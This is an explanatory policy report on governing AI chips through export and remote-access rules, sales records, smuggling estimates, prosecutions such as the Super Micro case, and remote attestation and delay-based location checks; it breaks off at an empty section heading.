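# On-chip governance of AI compared with data-center inspection and cloud oversight

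## What compute rules require and how they are evaded

On-chip governance of AI is the use of features in AI chips to verify or enforce rules about who holds the chips, who uses them and for what. An AI chip is a data-center processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and compute is the computing power these chips supply for training or running AI systems. The features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, sit in the chip, in its firmware or in a device attached to it. Hardly any of them are used for enforcement today. Governments that restrict AI chips, especially the United States, still depend on sales records, inspections and intelligence gathering, and have recently begun to impose duties on companies that rent out compute.

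A compute rule is any legal or agreed limit on who may hold AI chips, who may use them, or for what. Regulators focus on chips because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of an AI system, are easy to copy and leave little trace. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for regulating chips partly because the compute used to train the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. They are expensive and use a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists an alleged case of about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 a chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them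 draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling.

One weakness of compute rules is that chips and algorithms both improve, so a given capability needs less hardware each year. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that a limit meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to cover more hardware over time, at a growing cost to exporters and users.

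### Four kinds of rule

Export limits restrict which buyers may receive chips. The United States first imposed them on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later to catch products designed to fall just below the thresholds, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide license requirement, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Sellers already needed a license for about 40 countries at that point, and the government added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

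The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, also requires a license for sales to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that this applies even when the buyer is located elsewhere. BIS can approve these sales. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny applications for certain chips bound for China and began judging them case by case. Reuters cites congressional data showing approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

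Remote-access limits restrict the use of chips in another company's data center over a network. BIS used to advise that a firm selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside export law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import, until a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 required licenses for large rentals of this kind. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect that tighter rules on renting would push some firms toward buying and smuggling hardware, while easier purchases would reduce demand for rented chips. A government that monitors only rentals or only purchases may therefore mistake a shift from one to the other for a drop in overall access to chips.

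Domestic rules place duties on the companies that develop AI systems, wherever their chips came from. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. The UN board describes a stricter scheme, in which a developer gives notice before training a highly capable model and the compute provider checks that notice before granting access. Authorities can enforce domestic rules through courts and police, but they get most of their information from developers, and the board holds that such self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

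Agreements between states to limit compute exist so far only as proposals. Enforcement would have to work between rivals that cannot compel each other and do not trust each other's hardware. The UN board reports that expert estimates of what it would take for chip features to do this range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Measuring compute

A rule that limits powerful chips needs a measure of power. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

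TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it handles shorter numbers. The H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is about the same. The US control list covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and a lower limit applies to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main limit.

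Researchers often add up mixed stocks of chips using a related unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A newer chip may count for two or more. Neither unit reflects memory or the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster trains a model.

Suppose BIS has licensed the export of 10,000 H100-class chips to an operator in a third country, on condition that the chips stay in one named data center and that the operator does not resell them or, without authorization, rent them to companies with Chinese parents. At $25,000 each, the chips cost $250 million. Their aggregate TPP is about 158 million. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies from 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)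 equates to about 750 H100s, so this operator would need a further license after renting about a thirteenth of its chips to such customers.

At full speed, the same fleet of 10,000 H100s performs about 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed, and at a third of it the fleet would take five weeks.

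### What enforcement has to find out

An authority may need to know five things about those 10,000 chips: where each one is, who owns it, who uses it, how much they use it, and what they run on it. To enforce an export limit, the authority needs to know the location and the owner. For a remote-access limit, it needs to know the user and the amount of use, and for a domestic duty, the amount of use and the nature of the work. For an agreement between states, it might need all five, depending on what the parties had promised.

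Confirming a chip's location, its user or its use establishes little about the other two. A chip confirmed to be in the licensed building may be working for a barred customer in another country, and a customer with valid paperwork may be running a job that the license forbids. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore separates checking end users, meaning whether those who acquire or access compute are legitimate, from checking end use.

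The questions also get harder roughly in the order given. Location is a physical fact, but ownership is a legal matter, and the name on the invoice may hide a parent company elsewhere. Users can be hard to trace because computing time can pass through several resellers. Cloud providers already meter how much computing each customer uses for billing, so they can answer that question more easily than a government can. Inferring what a customer is running takes much closer monitoring, and Tang and Tran found that members of their working group were wary of it because of privacy concerns. The UN board judges that some of what regulators most want to know about AI models is difficult even for developers to verify directly.

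CNAS wrote in 2024 that exporters and Commerce officials had no reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. As of July 2026, IAPS still described BIS as underfunded and working with outdated technology.

### Eight evasion routes

An evasion route is a way of breaking a compute rule without the authority noticing. Official documents, court records and press reports point to eight such routes.

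- Diversion after sale is the movement of a chip from its authorized buyer or place to an unauthorized one. Smuggling typically starts this way, CNAS notes, with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer.
- Purchase through front companies puts an acceptable buyer in front of a barred one, so that the sale itself looks lawful. Registering a company takes days, and exposing it can take investigators years.
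- Remote rental leaves the chips where the license put them and gives a barred customer the use of them over a network. A White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had accessed high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, as The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports.
- Privately owned clusters are large groups of chips that a developer owns and runs for itself. No cloud provider stands between the developer and the machines, so nobody outside the firm checks the user or meters the work.
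- Splitting use below a threshold divides one large job among accounts, providers or sites, each too small to attract scrutiny. If a job could run across ten clusters, members of Tang and Tran's working group reckoned, the threshold would have to fall about tenfold, and many more lawful users would come under it.
- False description of the workload means declaring a permitted purpose and running something else. It matters wherever a rule turns on purpose, as the US remote-access rule does in exempting commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for people.
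- Undeclared sites are data centers that an operator or a state has kept off the list it gave to the authority. They matter most for agreements between states, where inspectors normally visit what the parties have declared.
- Chips outside the scheme are those that a rule or a mechanism does not reach, because they are older than it or come from a maker it does not bind. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and no feature that Washington requires of Nvidia would appear in them.

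Some of these arrangements are lawful in themselves. Owning a cluster breaks no rule, and much of the renting by Chinese firms was legal before November 2026. They become evasion when a duty applies and the arrangement hides a breach of it.

A host state, the country where a data center is located, may also refuse to cooperate. This makes all eight evasion routes harder to police, though it is not itself a ninth, since every operator in the country may still be following the rules. Foreign inspectors cannot enter, local courts will not enforce a demand for records, and a company that misleads the foreign authority faces no penalty at home. US licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip in China illustrate the problem. They restrict resale and prohibit unauthorized remote use, but Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can credibly audit those terms once both the chips and their users are in China.

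### The scale of smuggling

Public estimates of smuggling cover only chips physically moved into China, so they include diversion and front companies but not the rental of chips abroad. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a figure of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. The interviewee, Jacob Feldgoise, says that indictments and journalism have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Estimating how much more smuggling took place requires statistical models.

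CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) announced the first detailed one, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Part of their evidence came from shop windows. On three Chinese online marketplaces they found 132 listings for controlled chips, and the stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that model to 2025. Epoch AI then built its own and set the results side by side:

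| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. One of its two methods starts with allegations of diverted or missing chips, discounts them for error, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 vendors selling 204 to 12,000 chips each. The geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips, give a total of about 120,000 chips. Over the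 whole period, the first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000.

The detection rate is the least certain number here. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diversion has come to light, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Under that range, the true total could be anywhere from 1.25 to ten times the known amount. The three estimates are also less independent than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate.

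Customs figures offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds this gap consistent with $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also arise when two customs services classify the same goods differently.

In early October 2026, Nvidia said the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Infobae. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That share is too large to call insignificant, but two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer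 of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, than Megaspeed had imported. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

If both cases failed, the list would shrink to about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of China's other supply, and Nvidia's description would be close to fair. But the prosecutors' most specific claim, that $510 million of servers reached China in the spring of 2025, would alone roughly double that figure if true. Nvidia's description also covers only diversion that has been found.

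Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told lawmakers in a closed session on 1 December that the company never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). Two days later he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, The Straits Times reports. He blamed a very complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into machines and sell them to data centers and cloud providers.

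## Tracing chips through sales records and customer checks

Each company in that supply chain keeps records of what it bought, built and sold. US export law requires it to keep records on controlled chips for five years and give them to BIS on request. An investigator can use these records to trace a chip from the factory to its user without physically inspecting it, provided the records are truthful.

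### From the foundry to the data center

An AI chip usually passes through four or five companies. A foundry, most often TSMC, fabricates the silicon. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then attaches the memory, encloses the chip and tests it. A server maker such as Super Micro installs it in a server, typically with seven others, and sells the server to a distributor or directly to a data center operator. The licensed fleet of 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 such servers.

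| Step | Main records | Who holds them | What BIS can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Identity of the chip's designer, quantities, the designer's description of the chip | Foundry | Checks on the designer, and a license application if the chip may be an AI processor |
| Packaging and testing | Number of working chips, signed statement of the finished chip's characteristics | Foundry or packaging company | The same |
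| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the chips in each server, the order, the buyer's account of who will use it | Server maker | Customer checks and export papers, and a license application where the destination or buyer calls for one |
| Distribution | Invoices, resale orders, shipping papers | Distributors and freight companies | Copies on request |
| Installation | Equipment inventory, contracts with customers | Data center operator | Whatever the license or the law obliges the operator to show |

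These powers extend abroad. The United States claims authority over chips made in Taiwan because they are made with American technology. BIS kept that claim in its November 2026 rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the claim still applies after a foreign company has built the chip into a server. A distributor in Singapore therefore owes BIS the same records as one in Texas, although BIS cannot send agents to Singapore to seize them.

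BIS receives few of these records unless it asks. It gets an application naming the buyer and the end user before a licensed sale, and a customs filing when goods leave the United States. A server shipped straight from a Taiwanese plant to Malaysia produces no such filing. Until November 2026, that sale generally needed no license either if the buyer had no Chinese parent, so BIS might have held no document about it.

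The November rule fills part of this gap. Sellers now need a license to send advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries on its list and to Brazil. Buyers with a US parent are exempt, but the seller must report these sales to BIS monthly, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the four Southeast Asian countries ranked among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. He expects smugglers to move to countries outside the list, and proposes that Washington at least see every purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars, wherever the buyer is.

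Paper checks at the foundry can cover chips that no American company designed. Huawei obtained millions of pieces of silicon for its Ascend AI chips from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company, Sophgo, according to a letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. TSMC knew that Sophgo had placed the orders but not that they were for Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any chip made with advanced processes is a controlled AI processor unless an exemption applies.

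The foundry checks fell into doubt four months later, when the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement. Moolenaar wrote that foundries had generally followed the checks anyway, while McGuire says that Commerce was not enforcing them. The November 2026 rule ended the doubt by requiring a license, whatever the destination, for advanced AI chips from any designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized. Some of the burden falls on lawful firms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approval.

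### What a seller has to know

Much of a seller's liability depends on what it knows. US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS can fine even a company that unknowingly exports without a required license. Knowledge matters most where the need for a license depends on the buyer's plans, such as when a data center intends to rent chips to Chinese companies.

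BIS publishes examples of red flags, meaning circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. A buyer may refuse to explain what the goods are for, order products that do not suit its business, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. The seller must then investigate and find a satisfactory explanation before shipping. If it ships anyway and the goods are diverted, the ignored red flag becomes evidence of the seller's knowledge.

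Sellers commonly ask the buyer for an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. For the 10,000 chips, the operator would name its data center and promise not to resell them. A dishonest operator can easily sign a false statement, but the signature makes it harder for the operator to claim later that it misunderstood the terms. Making a false statement to obtain controlled goods is itself an offense.

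The seller also has to find out who owns the buyer, since a Chinese ultimate parent triggers the license requirement wherever the buyer is. BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that this rule had applied since November 2023. Sellers have to trace ownership to the top of the chain, often through company registers that name only the immediate owner. A nominee shareholder, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, can hide the real owner.

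Checking names against the government's lists of restricted parties is easier, and software does most of it. The Entity List names organizations that need a license to receive specified American goods, and the Denied Persons List names people and firms barred from all export transactions. The Unverified List covers companies whose good faith the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not confirm, for example because it could not complete an end-use check, a visit by officials to see that exported goods are at the location stated on the license. All three lists work by name, so a newly registered company appears on none of them. In 2025 BIS tried to extend restrictions automatically to companies owned by listed parties, but it then suspended that measure until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

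Under the November 2026 rule, a seller that supplies a foreign data center without a license must now obtain and keep records of the center's checks on its own customers. National Law Review calls a center's refusal to supply enough information a red flag to resolve before the sale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a harsher consequence, in which the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

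Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the seller's liability depends on what it knew when it made the sale. If the operator later changes how it uses the chips, the operator or whoever then holds them must seek authorization. The seller must warn the buyer of this, but its records may contain nothing about the chips after that.

### Where the trail breaks

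The main weakness of this system is resale, because each seller normally sees only the next buyer. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips quietly sells 2,000 of them, in 250 servers, to a shell company with little real business. The server maker's file still correctly shows a lawful sale to a licensed operator, and only the operator and the shell company have records of the second sale. If the shell company resells the servers and then dissolves, an investigator who traces them to it through the operator's invoice will find no one there to question.

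A domestic sale can conceal an export in the same way. The Wire China reports that in October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each carry up to eight chips, from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hao Global's representative told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the goods in North Carolina, and they traveled through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong. To Lenovo, this was a domestic sale of up to 480 chips, which needs no export license.

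Authorized dealers are not always a safeguard either. In November 2025, US authorities arrested four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China. Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that one of them owned a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's products.

The Super Micro case is a more serious test, because the people accused include senior staff of the company that was supposed to do the checking. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company acting as a front for customers in China bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth $510 million allegedly reached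 China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. That is about twice the value of the entire licensed fleet in the running example.

The Southeast Asian company's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false documents that named their own firm as the end user, and a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. Super Micro's compliance staff checked files and also sent auditors to see the machines. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports that the auditors allegedly found non-working replicas carrying transferred serial-number labels. Prosecutors say that Sun once sent photographs to an auditor who was elsewhere, at entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

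Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to break export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's part in it or the full $2.5 billion.

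If the allegations are true, they also show a limit of serial numbers. A number on an invoice identifies a chip only when someone reads the same number from the chip itself, so an auditor who compares a list with the labels on servers verifies only the labels. A cryptographic chip identity, a secret key stored in the silicon that lets a chip prove which one it is, would link the record to the physical chip, particularly if a registry tracked the chip's owners.

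### What public records reveal

Researchers outside government have tried to trace chips through the purchasing records that Chinese state institutions publish. The largest recent attempt to combine such records with trade data is by C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that gets most of its money from the US government. It used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and identified three channels by which chips reach China.

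Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts for many products, and the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia's goods. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a state telecommunications institute contracted for four A100 chips, which the United States had barred from China since October 2022. Such a contract proves that a restricted chip was for sale, but not when it arrived, and some A100s may have entered China before the ban.

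The second channel was trade through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went on to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The customs data are poor evidence of value. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that some records lacked weights and freight costs or listed suspiciously round sums. Chips also travel to Vietnam for legitimate testing, and a shipment bound for a test plant can look the same in the data as one bound for a smuggler.

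The third channel is opaque ownership. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware describes the $4.6 billion as chips that reached China, but C4ADS's summary describes only Megaspeed's imports and ownership, so the sum does not belong in a total of smuggled goods.

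Without it, the documented total is about $15 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 would be worth about $11.7 billion at $25,000 a chip, so C4ADS traced roughly 0.13% of that. Both figures can be right, because C4ADS counted only chips that a document named outright, and its procurement records covered about six months. Private companies, which probably buy most of the smuggled chips, do not publish their contracts. An earlier C4ADS search of government records covered several years and also found a small sum, $6.48 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

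Searches of procurement records are good at identifying buyers and intermediaries. Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and mapped 374 companies involved in them, including shell companies and defense universities. C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and found some organizations that were already on the Entity List. Screening by name would have stopped these organizations from ordering directly from an American seller, but not from buying through an intermediary. C4ADS therefore recommends that sellers trace ownership, visit customers and verify deliveries after shipment.

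### Prosecution and rewards for informants

Despite these failures, sales records and customer checks have advantages that no new chip feature can offer soon. They cover chips already sold, including the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI believes are in China. They require no hardware redesign and do not rely on the chip's own functions. The same methods work for an Nvidia server and for silicon that a front company orders from a foundry.

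Records also give prosecutors evidence they can use in court. Officials might learn from a satellite image or a missing reply from a chip that 2,000 machines had gone, but a conviction requires evidence of who moved them and what those people knew. Orders, messages and false declarations supply that evidence, and forging them creates further offenses. In August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). But these cases take time. Prosecutors charged the Super Micro defendants about ten months after the busiest weeks of the alleged scheme, long after the servers had left.

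Interested parties write the records, so the best evidence that a record is false often comes from their own employees. Accountants, warehouse staff and freight clerks can see that a declared destination is false, but they have little reason to risk their jobs by reporting it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, sponsored by Senator Mike Rounds, would pay them to do so. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* describes it as a whistleblower incentive program within BIS. Informants whose information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026).

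US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If the operator in the running example diverted 2,000 chips worth $50 million, the penalty could reach $100 million and the reward $10 million to $30 million. But a front company with no assets may never pay its fine, which would leave no money for a reward. The incentive would therefore work best against established manufacturers, distributors and data center operators that can pay.

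Informants can already seek rewards in some ways. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, and a Justice Department pilot program for corporate whistleblowers. The False Claims Act mainly concerns money owed to the government, such as evaded tariffs, or paid out by it, so it is poorly suited to cases where a smuggler owes the Treasury nothing. A BIS reward program would cover the export offense directly.

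The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it without a vote, and CongressDocket listed no further step as of June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill in April by 43 votes to 1, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named the three chip measures in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, and the bill's whistleblower program was not among them. Unless Congress enacts the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

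## Checking a chip's identity and location remotely

A remote check tests the chip itself rather than its label, using a secret key that the manufacturer put into the silicon. An authority could run this check over a network on all 10,000 chips in the licensed fleet every day without sending anyone to the data center. If a server also times the exchange of messages, the delay gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

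### How a chip proves its identity

A chip's cryptographic identity consists of two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key produces digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from the matching private key, but cannot produce one. The check takes five steps:

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a different private key in each chip. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's public documents place the key on the die itself, where it is small and difficult to remove.
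2. The chipmaker issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. To test the chip, a server sends it a challenge, a random number that the server has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature and the certificate.
5. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, and the certificate against the chipmaker's own key. If there is a registry of chips, the server then looks up who should own this one and where it should be.

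The challenge has to be new each time. Otherwise the holder of a chip could record one good reply and send it again after moving the chip.

A signed reply that also describes the chip's condition is called an attestation. In Nvidia's version, software on the customer's server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, and the chip signs them. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates for each firmware build, and returns a pass or a fail. Intel (2026) has added Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips to its own attestation service.

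The dummy machines alleged in the Super Micro case would have failed this test regardless of their labels, because a dummy has no private key. An auditor would have had to check every machine, though, since valid replies from a few would have shown little about the rest.

### Recording resale in a registry

A chip's key does not show who owns the chip, so ownership would be recorded in a chip registry, a central database with an entry for each chip. IAPS's 2024 study *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that each entry include a unique identifier, the company that bought the chip, and the place or country of use.

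In the earlier example, the operator of the 10,000 chips sells 2,000 of them to a shell company. If the rules required both parties to report the sale, the authority could screen the buyer before changing the registered owner. The buyer's data center would then have to return replies signed with the same 2,000 keys.

If an operator secretly sold 2,000 chips, the registry would still list it as their owner. When the chips failed to reply to regular checks, the operator would have to explain why. With paper records alone, an investigator would have to find the operator's invoice to learn that a sale took place.

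IAPS compares this with the registers of stolen phones that mobile networks keep. Every phone has a unique number, and a network refuses service to a phone whose number is on the list. The comparison works less well for enforcement than for identification, because a stolen phone is of little use until it joins a network, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train a model without any outside connection.

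A registry would also share some weaknesses of sales records. It would still rely on a declaration of who owns the chip, which a nominee could sign. The chip's key would confirm that the declared chip exists, but not who controls the company that declared it.

### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification uses the same exchange of messages to limit where the chip can be. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the challenge and measures the time until the signed reply arrives. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). Because the signal has to go out and come back, each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

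maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

Suppose the licensed data center is in Malaysia, and one of its chips answers a server in Singapore in 3 ms. The chip must then be within 300 km of that server. This rules out Shenzhen, in southern China, which is some 2,600 km from Singapore, because a chip there would take at least about 26 ms to answer. The reply does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because the 300 km circle around the server also includes Singapore itself and part of Sumatra. Landmarks in other cities would give further circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

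The calculation gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from any distance. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traces a packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, against about 7,500 km in a straight line. It also gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. A reply that took 356 ms would show only that the chip is within a radius of 35,600 km, which covers the whole planet. The time the chip takes to sign the challenge also counts toward the total, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius.

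Fiber speed is itself an assumption, since some signals travel faster than light does in glass. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. The choice matters most for replies of middling speed:

| Round trip to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be, at fiber speed | Farthest the chip can be, at vacuum speed | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
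|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | At fiber speed only |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

Based on some experiments with real response times, IAPS judged that a test using the cautious assumption would often fail to clear chips that were close enough, perhaps in more than half of cases. The cutoff also depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden point. The Chinese island of Hainan is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a test meant to exclude all of China would need a reply within about 20 ms if signals travel at the speed of light in fiber, or 13 ms if they travel at its speed in a vacuum.

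GPS would be far more precise than delay-based checks, locating a chip to within about 3 to 100 meters, but its signals are easy to falsify and often do not get through the walls of a data center. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wireless networks depend on insecure public systems and would usually need an antenna on the chip. Delay-based checks place a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, according to IAPS, but probably need no new hardware. CAIS Action Fund, which supports a legal mandate, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*.

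None of these delay figures is precise enough to confirm that the chips stay in one named building, as the example license requires. If the operator moved 2,000 chips across town, their replies would take almost the same time as before. IAPS suggests that an authority could record each chip's usual response time and investigate sudden changes. But a new cable or a different route through the internet can cause the same change, so a sudden change would justify little more than an inquiry.

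Confirming that a chip is outside a forbidden country is much easier than finding its exact location, and IAPS recommends starting with that check. In the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, a few landmarks for each region would probably be enough, because China and Russia are far away. Near their borders, a landmark might cover only one city. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul could rule out China only for chips that replied in under 6 ms.

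### The H100 demonstration and the cost

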